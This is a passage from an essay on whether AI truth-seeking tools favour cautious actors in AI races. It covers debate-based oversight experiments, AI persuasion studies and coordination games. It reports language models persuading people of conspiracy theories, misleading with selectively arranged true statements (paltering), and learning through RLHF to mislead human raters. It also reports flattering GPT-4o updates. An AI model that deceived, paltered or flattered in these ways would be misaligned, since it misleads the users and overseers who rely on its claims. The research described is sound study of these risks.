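The side that is wrong may agree to such a debate because it doesn't know it is wrong. Alexander tells a parable in which a psychiatrist's patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She suggests that they both take the medicine, and he agrees because he expects it to cure her. A laboratory that sincerely believes its system is safe might accept an honest safety review for the same reason. Alexander adds that half the time the psychiatrist is the one who recovers, and a review could likewise show that the laboratory's critics are wrong.

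### When debate favours the wrong side

One criticism is that a tool can favour one side for reasons other than being right. Shouting favours the loud, long meetings favour people with free time, and rules against showing emotion favour people who stay calm easily. Competitors also try to move a contest to settings that favour them. A company with 200 engineers may prefer a long technical hearing to a short one, whatever the facts are, because an opposing campaign group with three staff can't read all the documents.

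Alexander himself raised another problem in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. On some questions, the easy arguments favour the wrong answer and only the difficult ones favour the right one, so people who study the question a little may move away from the truth. Alexander calls these questions epistemic traps. His own view of minimum wages changed repeatedly over the years. By age 30 he knew of one review of 64 studies that found no harm and another of more than 100 that found a good deal of harm.

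Shallow debate can also lead a whole society to the wrong conclusion. Alexander thinks that paying members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year would cost each American about $2 and could easily pay for itself by attracting slightly better candidates. But he expects to lose that argument on television, where an opponent needs only one sentence about starving single mothers. More debate makes the problem worse if it is just as shallow.

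In arguments about dangerous technology, one side's case can be much easier to make than the other's. Saying "It has worked every time so far" takes two seconds, but explaining why a thousand successful tests can't rule out a one-in-a-million failure takes several minutes. The easier argument can also favour caution, as when a vivid story about a disaster is more persuasive than dull accident statistics. A tool that summarises each side in a paragraph could therefore mislead in either direction.

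Critics also object to the phrase "the good guys", which combines being right about the facts with having good aims.

### Three separate claims

Anyone who expects truth-seeking tools to favour cautious actors must make three independent assumptions: that true statements are easier to argue for than false ones, that accurate beliefs help good goals more than bad ones, and that the cautious position is correct.

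It is easy to prove that a death cap mushroom is poisonous, but the proof is as useful to a poisoner as to a cook. It also has no bearing on whether cautious people are right about anything else.

Accurate beliefs can help good goals more than bad ones, even when the truth is hard to argue for. A charity that wants to cure people needs to know which of its treatments works, while a sham charity doesn't care. The best treatment may be the boldest one, and the evidence for it may be a small statistical difference that would persuade nobody at a public meeting.

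Cautious people can also be right and still lose the argument. In 1925 American public-health researchers warned that lead in petrol would poison people. The industry prevailed, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996. Knowing more about lead's chemistry would have helped the companies that sold leaded petrol as well as their critics.

The claim about goals is the weakest of the three as a general rule, because accurate information helps people whatever their goals are. A map of a mountain pass helps rescuers find a lost climber, and it also helps smugglers avoid the border post. If the rescuers already know the way, the smugglers gain more from the map.

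Accuracy might still favour good goals overall, for two reasons. First, Finnveden argues that most disasters would be unforced errors. Second, many harmful plans depend on somebody else being wrong. A better forecaster may help a fraudster choose victims, but victims who also have it may see through the fraud. This second reason fails if only the fraudster has the tool.

Some tools also help people carry out projects, as well as form accurate beliefs. In a comment on *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Dan of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, distinguishes rationality techniques from productivity tricks. A rationality technique helps people get more done when that is a good idea. The project planner described earlier is a productivity trick by this definition, since it speeds up good and bad projects alike. The fault finder is closer to a rationality technique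 because it may show its user that a project isn't worth finishing.

The cautious position is correct in some cases and wrong in others. Teller's fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was mistaken, so an honest debate on that point should have favoured going ahead. Suppose a board must decide whether to halt a project, and one option is correct. If *q* is the chance that halting is correct and *t* is the chance that debate leads the board to the correct option, the board halts with probability *qt* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*).

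| Chance that halting is correct | Board halts if debate is no better than a coin toss | Board halts if debate is right 80% of the time | Board halts if debate is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 38% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 62% | 68% |

Better debate makes the board more cautious only if caution is correct more than half the time. Even in the first row, the board makes better decisions because it stops fewer projects that should continue.

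The model also assumes that the facts determine which option is correct. Two actors who agree on a 15% risk of disaster can still disagree about whether to accept it, as in the threshold model, and evidence about the risk will not resolve that disagreement.

### Debates in front of a judge

Researchers have used AI to test whether true statements are easier to argue for. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two AI debaters a story and a question with two possible answers, and had each defend a different one. A judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations that a program had checked against it.

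After the debates, AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This suggests that the correct answers were easier to defend, because the debates would not have helped the judges if both answers had been equally easy to defend.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI judges weaker than the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone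 had the same information. Stronger debaters helped the judges less than Khan's results had suggested.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from passing on hidden facts that the judge can trust. This suits a dispute about what a company's test logs contain, if both sides can read the logs and a program checks the quotations, but it is much less suited to a dispute about whether a new kind of AI will be safe, because nobody has a text that contains the answer.

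### One persuader and no opponent

Most people who consult a chatbot hear only one side. Early results with a single AI persuader were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

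But the AI had argued only for the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, rating it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some of them and against it with the others.

A version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.7 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version gave similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. People also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI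 rose more after hearing the arguments in favour.

True arguments had two advantages. Shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common when the AI argued against the theory as when it argued for it (16% compared with 8%). And when the AI had argued for the theory, a second conversation reversed the effect, leaving people less convinced than when they had started. However, in that conversation people learned immediately that the AI had misled them and heard its specific false claims rebutted, which real deceivers don't arrange for their victims.

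In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at lowering belief in conspiracies, by 11.2 points, but now raised belief by only 4.8. Part of the change occurred because, in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-4o didn't really do so and often argued against it. After allowing for this, debunking changed belief by only 3.2 points more than promotion did.

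The remaining persuasion came mostly from accurate statements that the AI selected or arranged to give a false impression, a practice called paltering. A racing company could do the same by listing a hundred tests that its system passed and leaving out how few covered the main danger. A fact-checker that examines one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong.

Later experiments may explain why the truth had so little advantage without the instruction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also compared arguments for true and false claims. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already confident of their view, and only in conversations, not when people saw just a hint. People with little confidence may lack the knowledge to resist either kind of argument. Costello's participants were all unsure, so one would expect the truth to have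 little advantage among them.

This is a problem for debates about new technology, since hardly anyone starts with well-founded confidence about something that doesn't exist yet. The advantage was also smaller when the persuader was an AI rather than a person, and it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

### Computing asymmetric persuasion

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes asymmetric persuasion as a goal for developers. They would compare how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. He gives no formula, but the comparison is simple to compute.

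Testers need questions whose answers they know. They have the AI argue for the right answer with half the participants and for a wrong one with the other half, and measure how much each group's confidence in the answer it heard rises. The score is the rise for the right answer divided by the average of the two rises. For example, if confidence rises by 12 points for the right answer and 8 for the wrong one, the average is 10 and the score is 1.2. A score of 1 means that the AI persuades people equally well of true and false things, and 2 means that it can persuade them only of true things.

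The same two numbers can be used to calculate what share of an AI's conversations must argue for the truth for it to make people's beliefs more accurate on average. If *T* is the shift towards the truth and *F* the shift away from it, and the effects simply add up, that share must exceed *F*/(*T* + *F*), which is 8/20, or 40%, in the example. The table applies both calculations to the conspiracy experiments and treats the theories as false, which most of them probably are.

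| Version of GPT-4o | Shift when arguing against the theory | Shift when arguing for it | Score | Honest share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.94 | 53% |
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.04 | 48% |
| Told to be truthful | 11.2 | 4.8 | 1.40 | 30% |

With the truthful version, beliefs would still improve slightly even if deceivers held twice as many conversations as honest users. Deceivers using the first version would sway beliefs more than honest users even if both held the same number. But the instruction protects people only if the deceiver can't remove it, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

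A high score doesn't make a tool safe. An AI that shifts beliefs by 30 points towards the truth and 20 away from it also scores 1.2, but it can do far more damage than the one in the example. The score also depends on the questions, since almost any AI would score well if the false claim it had to argue for was that Paris is in Spain. In 2024 Finnveden noted that models in one of Google DeepMind's tests seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than false ones, whereas Costello and colleagues found no such advantage with the ordinary GPT-4o.

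Finnveden suggests raising the score by helping people to distrust unsupported statements from an AI while still believing those that come with an argument they can spot-check. An honest user loses little, because they can usually show support for true claims.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Making an AI more persuasive may also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate.

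In Khan's experiment, by contrast, more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Khan's debaters, unlike a persuader working alone, faced an opponent who could expose a bad argument and a program that checked quotations.

AI now also persuades better than skilled people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people state their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a debater. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could earn bonuses for success. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI raised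 over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After the debaters had practised against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of about 50 words, it did no better than the debaters.

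These experiments can't show whether the truth has an advantage, because policy proposals don't have a right answer in the way factual questions do. They show that a persuader can win by using more words, which anyone with a good model can produce easily. A racing laboratory with the newest model could out-argue a regulator that has the better case but only human staff. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

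A regulator holding a hearing could give both sides the same short word limit. That would remove the advantage of submitting more material, but it would also favour the side with the simpler argument. By Alexander's reasoning about epistemic traps, that side may be the one that is wrong.

### Training towards what satisfies people

A tool can mislead even if neither its builder nor its user wants it to. Developers train AI partly by having people rate its answers, and raters who can't check an answer can reward only how good it seems. Finnveden points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

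Suppose raters give an honest but unexciting answer 6 points out of 10, and give a confident false answer 10 if they miss the error and 0 if they catch it. If they catch it with probability *c*, the false answer scores 10(1 − *c*) on average, which is more than 6 when *c* is below 40%. Raters might catch 95% of errors about tomorrow's weather, so a false answer would average only 0.5 and training would favour honesty. They might catch 10% of errors about the effects of a new technology in ten years' time, in which case a false answer would average 9 and training would favour confident error.

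The resulting tool would have an excellent record on questions that people can check, but on other questions it would tend to give the answers they want to hear. Users who judged it by its record would place the most trust in its answers to the questions they can't check, which are its least reliable.

Forethought's essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases where a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Forethought worries least about forecasting, where events eventually show which forecasts were right, and most about conceptual research, where it is hard to tell an explanation that clarifies something from one that merely feels satisfying. Very long-range forecasts are also hard to check in practice.

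There is experimental evidence of the effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on human preferences and then gave people a few minutes to judge its answers. On questions about long texts, the training didn't make the model more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. Ordinary users saw a milder version in an update to GPT-4o that made it too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

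Which actors gain from a tool trained on ratings depends on who does the rating. A laboratory under pressure to release a product may prefer reports that find it safe, and a tool trained on the laboratory's ratings would learn to write such reports. A campaign group's ratings could produce the opposite bias. Laboratories probably supply far more ratings than campaigners, so the bias seems more likely to favour racing actors, though nobody appears to have measured it.

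Mistaken trust can also last. Forethought describes "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre tool becomes popular early and then recommends itself over better ones. People who rely on such a tool may lose practice in reasoning for themselves. If true claims have an advantage only among people with confident views of their own, that loss would make later false claims more persuasive.

Using a second AI as the rater doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the second AI. Forethought hopes researchers can find training methods that lead towards the truth without a human judge at every step, such as having AI systems compete against each other, but says it has no clear picture of the solution. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for AI that makes its claims easy to prove wrong. In the example above, if this helped raters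 catch 50% of the errors instead of 10%, the false answer's score would fall from 9 to 5, below the honest answer's.

To detect the problem after training, Finnveden suggests letting people discuss a subject with the AI and then asking them factual questions about related topics. If they do worse than people who didn't use the AI, it is probably misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true and they enjoyed the conversation.

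## Whether the findings are public or private

Even an honest tool may change little if each user consults it alone. Users can share a tool without sharing its findings. For example, two laboratories might subscribe to the same forecaster and get the same warning about a planned system, while neither knows that the other asked. If a single institute instead ran a forecaster that nobody else could use and published every answer, its readers would know what everyone else had heard.

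A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but may think nobody else knows. When one of them says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

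Whether findings are public matters when people want to act only if others do. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* describes a protest that each person would join only if enough others came. A leaflet under every door might not bring people out, because each reader would have to guess who else had read it. An announcement in a crowded square would work better, because the people there would see that others had heard it too.

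### A warning that each side hears alone

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must decide whether to hold back a dangerous system or proceed with it. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A proceeds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each laboratory does best to hold back if the other does and to proceed if the other proceeds. If A expects B to hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and proceeding is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above 2/3.

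Suppose a tool warns both laboratories privately, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other has seen the warning. A laboratory that hasn't seen it would proceed, so *q* is at most 0.6. Even at 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and proceeding 2.6. Both laboratories therefore proceed and get 2 each, although both know about the danger and would have preferred to stop together. If an institute publishes the warning where neither can miss it, *q* can rise to nearly 1, which makes holding back worth about 4 and proceeding about 3. But publication doesn't guarantee restraint, because both laboratories will still proceed if each expects the other to do so.

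Private messages between the laboratories may not solve the problem. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why in 1989. Suppose A forwards the warning to B, their computers automatically confirm each message, and any message has a small chance of getting lost. If A receives no confirmation, either its message or B's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because B could confirm only if A's message arrived. A therefore thinks B probably hasn't received the warning and will proceed, so *q* is below 2/3 and A proceeds too. If B gets the warning but its own confirmation isn't confirmed, it reasons the same way about A, and the same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations.

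People rarely reason this far, and a few confirmations might satisfy them. Philosophers dispute whether anyone has common knowledge in the strict sense, in which each party knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Ordinary publicity may be enough if each laboratory would find it absurd to think the other had missed the news.

### When publication no longer helps

If a laboratory that proceeds alone gets 5 instead of 3, proceeding is worth 2 + 3*q*. That is more than the 4*q* from holding back for every *q*, so each laboratory proceeds even if it is certain that the other will hold back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Both laboratories would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but publishing the warning doesn't help, because doubt about the rival is no longer what makes them proceed.

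In general, if the payoff from proceeding alone is *T*, holding back requires *q* to be above 2/(6 − *T*), which is possible only when *T* is less than 4.

| Payoff for proceeding alone | Confidence needed in the rival | Private warning (60%) | Public warning (near 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Both can hold back | Both can hold back |
| 3 | 67% | Both proceed | Both can hold back |
| 3.5 | 80% | Both proceed | Both can hold back |
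| 5 | No level is enough | Both proceed | Both proceed |

Publication therefore changes the outcome only when *T* is between about 2.7 and 4. Above that range, publishing the warning helps only if someone also changes the payoffs. For example, a fine of 2 for proceeding alone would bring *T* back down from 5 to 3, making publication useful again.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits the chance of losing control of AI, so in this model no warning about that risk could change what the countries do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

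*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, the race would also risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each state should prefer that nobody builds it. In the paper's example, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 reversed, since otherwise cooperating would always be better.) With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will cooperate, so even a private warning might be enough to persuade it.

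*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, public findings would have to bring the 20% estimate below 10%.

The size of the danger can also determine which game the competitors are playing. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two companies deciding whether to start AI systems that design their own successors. A company gains 1 by starting, and each project causes expected damage of *r* to both companies. When the damage from two projects adds up, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma if *r* is 3/4. If *r* is instead 3/2, starting does a company more harm than good, so it holds back regardless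 of what its rival does.

The second project adds no danger if such systems either always cause a disaster or never do. An *r* of 3/2 then gives an assurance game, in which holding back requires *q* to be above 1/*r*, again 2/3. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. One lit candle could burn the house down, so if your neighbour lights one, you may as well light yours. He suspects that they would light the candles only out of habit, having always lit smaller ones safely.

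Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two cases. If the second project adds half as much damage as the first, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1 and an assurance game when it is between 1 and 2. Neither starts a project when *r* is above 2. A tool that raises both companies' estimate of *r* from 0.8 to 1.25 therefore makes publication useful when it was previously useless.

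Publication could also backfire when competitors fear disaster to different degrees. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a situation it calls Subversion, in which the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A public finding that frightened only the leader would give the other country that chance.

### Public statements by AI companies

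Some AI developers have tried to create common knowledge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

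Company leaders followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eleven weeks later, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI was by then calling for common standards so that companies that took longer over safety wouldn't lose out to faster competitors.

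This looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, since in an assurance game the companies would need only confidence in each other, not rules to protect them from losing out. But the statements may have given them too little confidence. They made it common knowledge that the companies saw a danger, but not that any of them would hold back, and a company loses very little by endorsing a slower pace. A company that delays training gives its rivals better evidence that it will hold back, because it loses something by delaying.

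### AI advisers as a way out of the race

A more hopeful idea is that AI could help end the race by advising against it. If companies, officials and voters come to rely on AI for policy analysis, and the AI reasons well, it should warn all of them when an uncontrolled race is likely to end badly. Each user could then expect rivals to have received the same warning.

The advice would have to be honest even when unwelcome. Developers have a commercial reason to train their models not to raise concerns about AI development, and a model trained to please may endorse whatever plan the user proposes.

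Supporters of the idea also admit that different groups may listen to different models, so some may follow cautious advice while others race ahead. Suppose five laboratories are racing, each has a 90% chance of following cautious advice, and any one that proceeds removes the benefit of restraint for the others. The chance that a laboratory's four rivals all hold back is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the two-thirds needed in the first game, so even a laboratory that fully believed the warning would proceed.

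The advice itself may be extreme. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models followed extreme policies when they played the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. If the extremes differ between models, laboratories with different advisers could move firmly in opposite directions. Worse, a model might convince its users that proceeding alone is worth 5. Those users would proceed whatever their rivals did, and rivals who knew this would proceed too.

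If all five laboratories relied on one model, they could be more confident of getting the same advice, but one error could mislead them all. Structured debates between models, or a shared public record of evidence, might bring the laboratories' views closer together without making them all depend on a single developer.

### The case for public forecasts

A laboratory's leaders could ask a private forecaster about their own plans, including questions that need confidential data they would never publish. But leaders who have staked their reputations on racing may not want to ask whether the race will end badly. If a forecast is public, their employees, investors and regulators can ask them about it. Unlike a private product, a public forecast also doesn't have to win customers, because chatbots can find it and include it in their answers.

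Public forecasts would be especially useful on hard questions about strategy. For example, a laboratory may race because it thinks a rival would handle powerful AI carelessly. The plan to race depends on how safely the last stage of the race would go, which few outsiders have studied in detail. A good forecast might persuade the laboratory to stop racing, although it might also make the laboratory more confident in its plan.

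Prediction markets rarely supply such forecasts. They attract money to popular questions that will soon have clear answers, and they pay traders for being right, not for explaining why. A trader who publishes a good argument also gives away an advantage. AI makes it easy to record a forecast's sources, its assumptions and the searches that found no contrary evidence. It can also store findings for later forecasts. Grants would be a better way to fund this work than sales, since most of the people who benefit would never pay for it.

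The case for publishing findings is strongest for information about hazards, whereas publishing who is ahead can make a close race more dangerous. Free publication also helps groups that can't afford to run the tool themselves, though richer actors can still commission extra private analysis.

### Making a finding credible to rivals

For a warning to work in the assurance game, a laboratory must believe it and also believe that its rival does. An American laboratory might fully trust an American institute and still proceed because it expects a Chinese rival to dismiss the warning as propaganda.

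Suppose the Chinese laboratory starts with a 20% estimate that a system is dangerous. An honest forecaster would warn about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. But the laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that any foreign operator would issue a warning regardless, to slow it down. Bayes' rule, which shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief, gives these results:

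| Who issues the warning | Chinese laboratory's new estimate |
|---|---|
| One operator with secret methods | 37% |
| One operator whose methods rule out deliberate bias | 67% |
| Three independent operators with secret methods | 76% |

Rivals could read an inspectable forecaster's instructions and sources and run it on their own computers. Forethought wants records that outsiders can audit, partly because such records would settle disputes about which tools deserve trust and so give people less reason to build misleading ones. The auditor's independence also matters. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired by an American company may reassure that company's board but would do little to reassure a Chinese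 laboratory.

A track record helps if the forecaster publicly registers its predictions in advance and can't delete the failures. Rivals could also choose some of the test questions. However, the evidence on rare disasters showed that success with ordinary questions is a poor guide to accuracy on catastrophes, so a record is better proof of honesty than of skill at predicting disasters.

Having several operators helps only if they are independent. If all three in the table used the same model and the same news reports, the second and third warnings would add little. Operators in rival countries would be more persuasive, especially if they published their answers at the same time so that none could copy another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gets some of this credibility by having governments with opposing interests approve its summaries line by line, but the process is slow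 and gives each government a chance to soften the wording.

### Manipulation and forecasts that change the outcome

Once public findings influence competitors, a company has a reason to manipulate those findings. It could plant misleading documents where a forecaster will find them, or pay for many studies of the risks that make its rival look bad. The incentive is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma. If both laboratories were going to proceed, one that frightens the other into holding back raises its own payoff from 2 to 5. In the assurance game it would get only 3, and it would get 4 by holding back too. Open methods make manipulation easier to detect, but they also let a manipulator see which sources to target.

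A trusted forecast can also change what it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a trusted forecaster in the assurance game publishes the chance that each laboratory will hold back. If the forecast is 50%, both proceed, and if it is 80%, both hold back. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% come true, and the forecaster's choice between them determines what happens.

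A forecast of disaster can also make itself wrong by persuading both laboratories to stop, and the forecaster then looks alarmist. A conditional forecast, such as the chance of disaster if both proceed, avoids predicting their decision, but nobody can check it if they stop.

Forethought notes that people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before such effects became serious, which leaves time to prepare. That may be less reassuring in a race between a few laboratories, where a forecast could change the outcome even if only a handful of leaders trusted it.

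### Trust that outlasts its reasons

People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. This cycle drives trust lock-in, in which an early but mediocre tool keeps its users. Forethought also sees a danger, perhaps a less likely one, that someone with an agenda will build a tool that looks neutral and use it to manipulate people. It considers tools for tracking misinformation especially exposed to lock-in, because a tool that many people trust to settle what is true has enormous influence.

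The need for common knowledge makes lock-in worse. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 95% chance that its rival will act on a warning from an old forecaster, but only a 50% chance that it will act on one from a new, more accurate forecaster. The new forecaster's warning can't support restraint, because 50% is below the required two-thirds. Each laboratory may therefore keep relying on the old forecaster even if both privately know the new one is better.

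Waiting for a perfect tool wouldn't prevent this. Forethought points out that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that it might be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left that position to others. Those worried people could instead publish the old and new forecasters' answers side by side for a year and announce a date for everyone to switch. Sweden solved a similar problem in 1967 by moving all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right on one September morning.

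## What Cold War analysis did to the arms race

During the Cold War, the American government used early versions of many of the tools described so far. It paid for planning studies, spy satellites, war games and second opinions, and has since declassified many of the results. The documents show what analysts reported and often what officials did next, but rarely show that officials acted because of the analysis, since every decision also had political, financial or technical causes.

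### Where to keep the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation it funded, where to base its nuclear bombers. The Air Force planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 medium bombers on 30 bases in the United States and fly them to about 70 overseas bases when war began. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND studied the question using systems analysis, which compares whole arrangements of aircraft, bases, fuel and defences by what they cost and achieve.

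Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) found in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* that overseas bases shortened the flight to Soviet targets but put parked bombers within easy reach of Soviet attack. Flying from the United States and refuelling in the air kept the bombers safer, but a campaign would cost 3.2 times as much that way as with refuelling on the ground. They therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only to refuel.

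The home bases were not safe either. With the defences planned for 1956, a surprise attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the 1,600 medium bombers, leaving 240 to 400. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, at least 1,280 would survive. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted radar warnings to trigger this evacuation automatically, with a threshold low enough that crews would practise it two or three times a year. They also separated the evacuation plan from the attack plan, so a false alarm need not start a war.

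According to the report itself, the Air Force was already changing its plans because the Soviet nuclear stockpile was growing, and the plans were moving towards the system the report preferred. The usual account nevertheless credits the study with the change. Other analysts had also noticed that the bombers were vulnerable. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) lists several studies of the problem, including some by the Air Force.

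The 1954 study aimed for the greatest striking power, which was not a cautious goal. The 1956 report concentrated on deterrence and said that matching the Soviets plane for plane was, in the strict sense, irrelevant to deterrence. If the United States had a large but unprotected force, the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first". Protecting the bombers would take about 5% of the money already planned for them and their defence. RAND thought that both countries could protect their forces, which would leave neither with much to gain from a surprise attack.

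The same reasoning also supported buying more weapons. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against long-range missiles. By 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* was urging the government to speed up its planned additions of hardened missiles, which sit in shelters built to withstand a nearby explosion.

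RAND anticipated being called alarmist and answered that it had generally assumed weaker Soviet forces than the intelligence agencies did. But American intelligence in the mid-1950s predicted far more Soviet long-range bombers than the Soviets built, so an analyst could stay below the official forecast and still exaggerate the threat.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the gap's size. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives their forecasts from the year before.

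| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programme and had the most to gain from a large missile gap, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. That doesn't prove bad faith, because nobody had good evidence. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

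The Corona satellites, which dropped capsules of exposed film back to Earth, returned their first pictures that August. During 1961 the CIA also received documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. According to a memo from that year, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the existing estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. In September the agencies agreed on a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which put the number at 10 to 25. The CIA's forecast of 150 was 6 to 15 times that number. Historians now usually put the true number at about four.

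Better information did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy had sped up missile production in the spring, before the new estimate, and he didn't reverse the decision. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

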